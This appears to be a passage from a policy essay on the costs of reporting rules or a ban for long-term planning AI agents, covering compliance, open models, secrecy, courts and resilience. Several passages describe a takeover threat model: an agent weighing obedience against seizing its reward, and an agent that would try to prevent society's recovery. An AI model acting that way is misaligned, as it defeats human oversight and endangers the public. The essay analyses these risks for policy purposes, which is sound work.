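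Even Wan's higher figure is affordable for the companies Commerce had in mind. It is just over 1% of the $70 million that a 10²⁶ FLOP training run cost at 2024 prices. For 15 companies it comes to $12 million a year. A hundred officials at $250,000 each would cost another $25 million, which leaves $13 million of the $50 million for secure computers and inspections. If the rule covered 200 companies at the same cost per company, the total would be about $200 million, and reporting would have to cut the chance of a $1 trillion loss by 1 in 5,000 to break even.

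There are still few good figures on what companies have spent complying with SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, but indirect evidence suggests that legislators find reporting tolerable. New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's, and the Illinois law adds a yearly outside audit. AEI usually favours free markets, but its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. States may not bear the cost of running such laws, since KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* lists a fee that makes large developers pay their share of a state's administrative costs.

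Audits probably cost companies more than reports do. In *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, Dunne (2026) compares the EU's product rules with a draft US federal bill, the Great American AI Act. He considers the American draft more onerous because it requires an independent assessor, whereas a manufacturer in the EU may declare that its own product complies. The EU has separate rules for general-purpose AI, so the comparison is weak evidence of what it costs to notify the European Commission of a large model.

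California's first year under SB 53 suggests that the state may be receiving too little information. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, concludes that California needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

### Small firms and open models

Compliance costs that a large company can easily absorb can ruin a small one. Fortune's *America’s AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) describes PerceptIn, a start-up whose compliance costs exceeded $344,000 per project, more than double its research and development costs. The company went out of business. State legislatures introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and passed at least 145, often with conflicting definitions of the same terms.

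PerceptIn's compliance costs came from AI rules in general, not from reports on powerful models, and Commerce certified that its rule would have no significant impact on small companies. But that certification depends on the rule's 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. A duty to report covered resources would deliberately include some small firms, because a start-up can now turn someone else's model into a planning agent for $10 million, and a law that exempted every small firm would miss such conversions.

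The report can be short. The start-up in the earlier example spends $25 million a year, and at Wan's higher figure, compliance would cost more than 3% of that. The eight-field report described earlier might instead take an engineer and a lawyer 40 hours between them, or about $4,000 at $100 an hour. The agency could ask for more only when an answer raised concerns. One federal form would also spare the start-up filing a different one in each state. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* likewise recommends that states harmonise their rules to reduce the burden on developers.

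CCIA suggested that a company with nothing new to report should only have to confirm that its earlier report still holds, which is sensible. It also asked for reports once or twice a year instead of quarterly, and for 60 days instead of 30 to answer follow-up questions. These changes would defeat the purpose of early warning. Company A, with its powerful base model, could finish a dangerous agent in five weeks, more than three weeks before its answers were due. A duty to report before particular events, such as the start of a training run, would give earlier warning than quarterly reports and would require nothing from a company in a year with no such events.

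Academics also worry that some publishers of open-weight models might decide not to release them at all if they had to report before every release. Much research on how models work depends on looking inside open-weight models in ways that a company's paid service doesn't allow. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, warned that compute thresholds could burden open-source projects while missing some high-performing models.

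Cohen discussed a similar complaint about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made developers liable for some catastrophic harms. He told the Center for AI Policy that he understood why researchers value open models, but compared these researchers to virologists who like to make viruses more dangerous to study them. He argued that "some things are better studied in a lab than in the wild," and that scientists see the benefits of their own work more vividly than the risks.

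The comparison supports restrictions only on models that are dangerous to release, as Cohen himself said. It also assumes that outside researchers can get into the lab, but a university can rarely afford the chips to run the largest models, and a company that keeps its weights secret decides who may examine them. If a government delays an open release, it should pay for secure facilities where independent researchers can study the model. Under a reporting duty alone, the model would still be released, and a university that wanted to train it on long tasks would only have to fill in the short form.

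### Moving the work abroad

Officials in Washington have taken seriously the fear that rules will drive AI development away. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, reports that the federal government opposed state AI laws because it worried that overregulation would have a chilling effect. Training can happen wherever there are chips and electricity. A company that moves takes its jobs, taxes and expertise with it, and the government it leaves then knows less than it did before the rule.

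A reporting duty gives companies little reason to move. A company that has spent billions on American data centres won't abandon them to save $815,500 a year. Moving its training abroad might not exempt it anyway, since the Commerce proposal covered American companies' foreign branches. Dunne expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, as global companies did with the EU's privacy law, GDPR, because running separate systems for separate markets is inconvenient.

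Protecting secrets could be a stronger motive for avoiding the rule than escaping paperwork. A developer might pay a lot to keep a new training method from a government it doesn't trust. A ban would change developers' incentives far more than a reporting rule, because a company that expects billions in profit from a long-term planning agent has a good reason to build it somewhere else.

### A government store of secrets

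A thief could use a register of covered resources to learn which companies are closest to a dangerous agent, where they keep the weights and how well they protect them. The Commerce Department described the information as "extremely sensitive" but proposed that companies submit notifications by email. CCIA asked the government to use a more secure method, collect only what it needs, and explicitly exempt the information from freedom of information requests.

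Exempting the reports from public records law is easy. The California Legislature's *SB 53* does this for incident reports and companies' assessments of internal risks. Theft is harder to prevent, so the register should leave out whatever would be most useful to a thief. Officials need to know, for example, that a company has 4,000 chips and rewards its model for six months of profit, but they don't need the weights, the code, or a description of the locks. Inspectors can read the security plan at the company's office without taking a copy. If the risk of a leak still raised the yearly chance of the $1 trillion loss by 1 in 20,000, reporting would have to prevent twice as much risk from other sources to break even as it would without leaks.

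The government might also misuse the register. Commerce based its proposal on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make sure American industry can supply the armed forces. The department said it needed the information partly to decide whether to stimulate the development of powerful models, and to make sure defence companies could use them. A register meant to prevent dangerous agents could therefore help a government choose which one to build. The act normally forbids officials to publish what companies tell them, but the president can lift this protection by finding that secrecy would harm national defence.

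A ban that exempted the government's own agencies would concentrate power further, since the state could become the only legal owner of the most powerful planning agents and would have a list of the companies that could make them. To prevent this, a statute should apply the ban and the reporting duty to government projects too, and make it a crime to use the reports for anything other than their intended purpose. It should also let an independent inspector check who has read the reports.

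### Entrenched incumbents

Regulation can protect large companies from competition, because a fixed compliance cost is a smaller share of a large budget. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The high price of regulating AI* cites studies that link the GDPR with fewer new apps and more concentrated markets. Large companies also have the lobbyists to shape the rules. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied against it.

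The GDPR is a poor guide to the effects of such a rule, because it applies to almost any company that handles Europeans' personal data. A reporting duty that covers 15 large companies and a few dozen ambitious start-ups would not affect the maker of a new weather app. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* expects more transparency to help competition, though that benefit comes from public information, not confidential reports. The lobbying over SB 53 suggests that the industry saw parts of the bill as a burden rather than as protection from competitors. But it also shows that companies can get the parts they dislike removed, and those that remain may hurt them less than their rivals.

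A ban raises a more serious competition problem. Companies that already have powerful base models would keep them, so if the government later relaxed the rules, they could finish an agent within weeks, while a newcomer would need a year or more. The government could reduce this advantage by announcing any relaxation well in advance.

### Officials who cannot use the reports

California sends its AI incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) lists the office's proposed budget as $3 billion and 1,914 posts, with most of the money for grants and disaster funding. The office's record with technology isn't encouraging. It expected to finish a new emergency call system by 2022 at a five-year cost of $132 million, but the state has since spent $457 million and the office now expects to finish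 in 2030. The committee's staff found that the office's earlier updates had omitted or understated significant problems.

Reading reports, however, is a very different job from replacing a telephone network in about 450 dispatch centres. Fifteen companies that report every quarter produce 60 reports a year. If each report takes an expert three days, one person could read them all. If 200 companies each reported twice a year, the office would need five or six people. CCIA's warning that quarterly reports would burden the officials as well as the companies is therefore a reason to hire a few more people rather than to collect less information.

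A government would have difficulty finding and keeping the right people. Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, but a co-author has gone to Anthropic and one of the report's advisers to OpenAI, which both usually pay far more than the government. A government could partly address this by paying independent experts to review the most technical reports. California passed a law in 2026 to create a framework for organisations that assess AI systems, and another to register AI auditors.

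### Challenges in American courts

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and software may count as speech. In the 1990s a district court agreed with Daniel Bernstein, the author of an encryption program, that the government restricted his speech by requiring a licence. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, point out that the ruling doesn't bind other courts. They think the amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights.

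This makes some parts of the 2024 proposal easier to defend in court than others. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept a licensing system for AI models if it has fair procedures. Classifying research as secret would be much harder to justify, because the government would have to show that publication poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. A reporting duty could face the same problem if it made researchers give notice before they published a training method. Requiring advance notice only for the release of weights would mostly avoid this.

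A duty to report compels speech, which can violate the First Amendment just as restricting speech can. Courts are generally more tolerant when a government requires a business to report plain facts than when it requires opinions. So companies should have to report how many chips they will use and how long after an action a reward can arrive, not how likely they think a catastrophe is. Self-incrimination is less of a problem than it would be if the law made people report finished agents, because holding a base model would remain legal and reporting one wouldn't mean admitting to a crime.

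Administrative law may be a bigger obstacle. Under the major questions doctrine, a federal agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. The Commerce Department therefore took a risk by relying on a 1950 law about military supplies. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law.

They also worry that agencies make rules too slowly for AI. The 2023 executive order lasted almost 15 months, and Commerce issued no final rule under it in that time. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year, it falls by almost three-quarters over the same period. Congress could avoid the delay by writing into the statute a formula that lowers the threshold automatically unless the agency objects.

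State laws face a further challenge. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that California and New York risk breaking a constitutional rule against state laws that burden interstate trade too heavily. They work for Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that would benefit from lighter regulation. Their argument doesn't apply to a federal reporting duty, since they say Congress should govern the national AI market.

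### Resilience instead of restriction

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, reject the idea that slowing AI's capabilities is the main way to keep society safe. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they would put more effort into resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They also want to reform institutions, which they think will determine the pace of change more than the technology will.

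If they are right about availability, a ban on long-term planning agents would give up a great deal and achieve little, because somebody would soon build such an agent from a model that anyone can download. Their own tests also suggest that the danger is further off than it looks. Expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that frontier agents wrote when asked to do open-ended research, and an agent that can't yet plan a decent research project seems unlikely to plan the takeover of a country's infrastructure.

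Cohen disagrees mainly about whether society could recover. He would rather accept some false alarms than wait until somebody knows how to build a safe long-term planning agent. Resilience works against a hacker who shuts down a power station, because engineers can restart it, but Mark and Scher doubt that it would work against a system more intelligent than people in general. An agent that meant to stay in control would try to prevent the recovery.

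Resilience can still make an attempt less attractive. In the earlier example of an agent that weighs obedience against seizing its reward, cutting the chance of success from 95% to 90% made obedience the better choice over any horizon. Better-defended power grids and computer networks would lower that chance for every agent, including those a government doesn't know about. Cohen's proposal offers no equivalent protection against an agent that somebody builds in secret.

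But society isn't resilient enough yet. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is rapidly becoming integral to American critical infrastructure, and that its adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. Funding for resilience is starting to arrive. Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI". That is 500 times the annual cost of the reporting regime.

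Reporting is compatible with both banning dangerous agents and preparing for them. A power company that wants to prepare for better hacking agents needs to know roughly when they will arrive, and a government that reads reports on unreleased models can warn it. Although Kapoor and colleagues disagree with Cohen about the ban, they accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, and they want more evidence on how close AI is to automating its own research. Developers know far more about that than outsiders do.

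### What would be lost without long-term planners

A ban limited to dangerously capable long-term planning agents would not affect most of today's agents. A coding agent, for example, typically finishes its task within hours. The ban would block products that companies are only starting to build, such as an agent that runs a business for a year or pursues a research programme without supervision.

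People could recover some of that value by doing the long-term planning themselves. Suppose a six-month project would cost $100,000 in professional labour. A manager could give a short-horizon agent one week's work at a time, judge each week's result on its own, and spend four hours deciding what comes next. At $100 an hour, the manager's time would cost $10,400 over 26 weeks. The project would keep most of the savings if the manager planned well. The loss would be larger in work where a machine could plan much better than any person, which is also where a long-term planning agent would be most dangerous.

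Bengio and colleagues propose a more ambitious substitute called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories that could explain the available data, and the other would answer questions by estimating probabilities across those theories. Neither would be trained to pursue a goal in the world. A scientist could ask what each theory predicts and run the experiment for which those predictions differ most. Bengio and colleagues argue that this would speed up research, including medical research, without agents that learn by reinforcement.

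Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for other agents. Before an agent acted, the system would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and a program would block the action if the estimate was too high. Bengio and colleagues expect the system's answers to become safer and more accurate with more computing power, because its training has a single best solution and more computing brings it closer to that solution. In 2025 this was still a research plan, so it is too early to count its benefits as offsetting the losses from a ban.

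Scientist AI might also need to be reported, because a system that accurately predicts the results of any action can be used to compare plans. Someone could write a short program that uses it to predict the results of a million business plans and then carries out the best one. The program and the model together would be an LTPA, even though the model alone has no goal. If the model were powerful enough, its weights would be a covered resource, because turning them into an LTPA would cost almost nothing more.

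Cohen, who co-wrote the Scientist AI paper, is less hopeful about the other alternatives. In March 2026 he judged that pessimistic agents, imitators of humans and myopic agents all appear to unavoidably lose some capability.

The cost of a ban depends heavily on how much less capable the safer designs are. If they could deliver 90% of the $100 billion a year that LTPAs would have earned, the ban would cost $10 billion a year. To break even, it would then have to cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss by 1 percentage point instead of 10.
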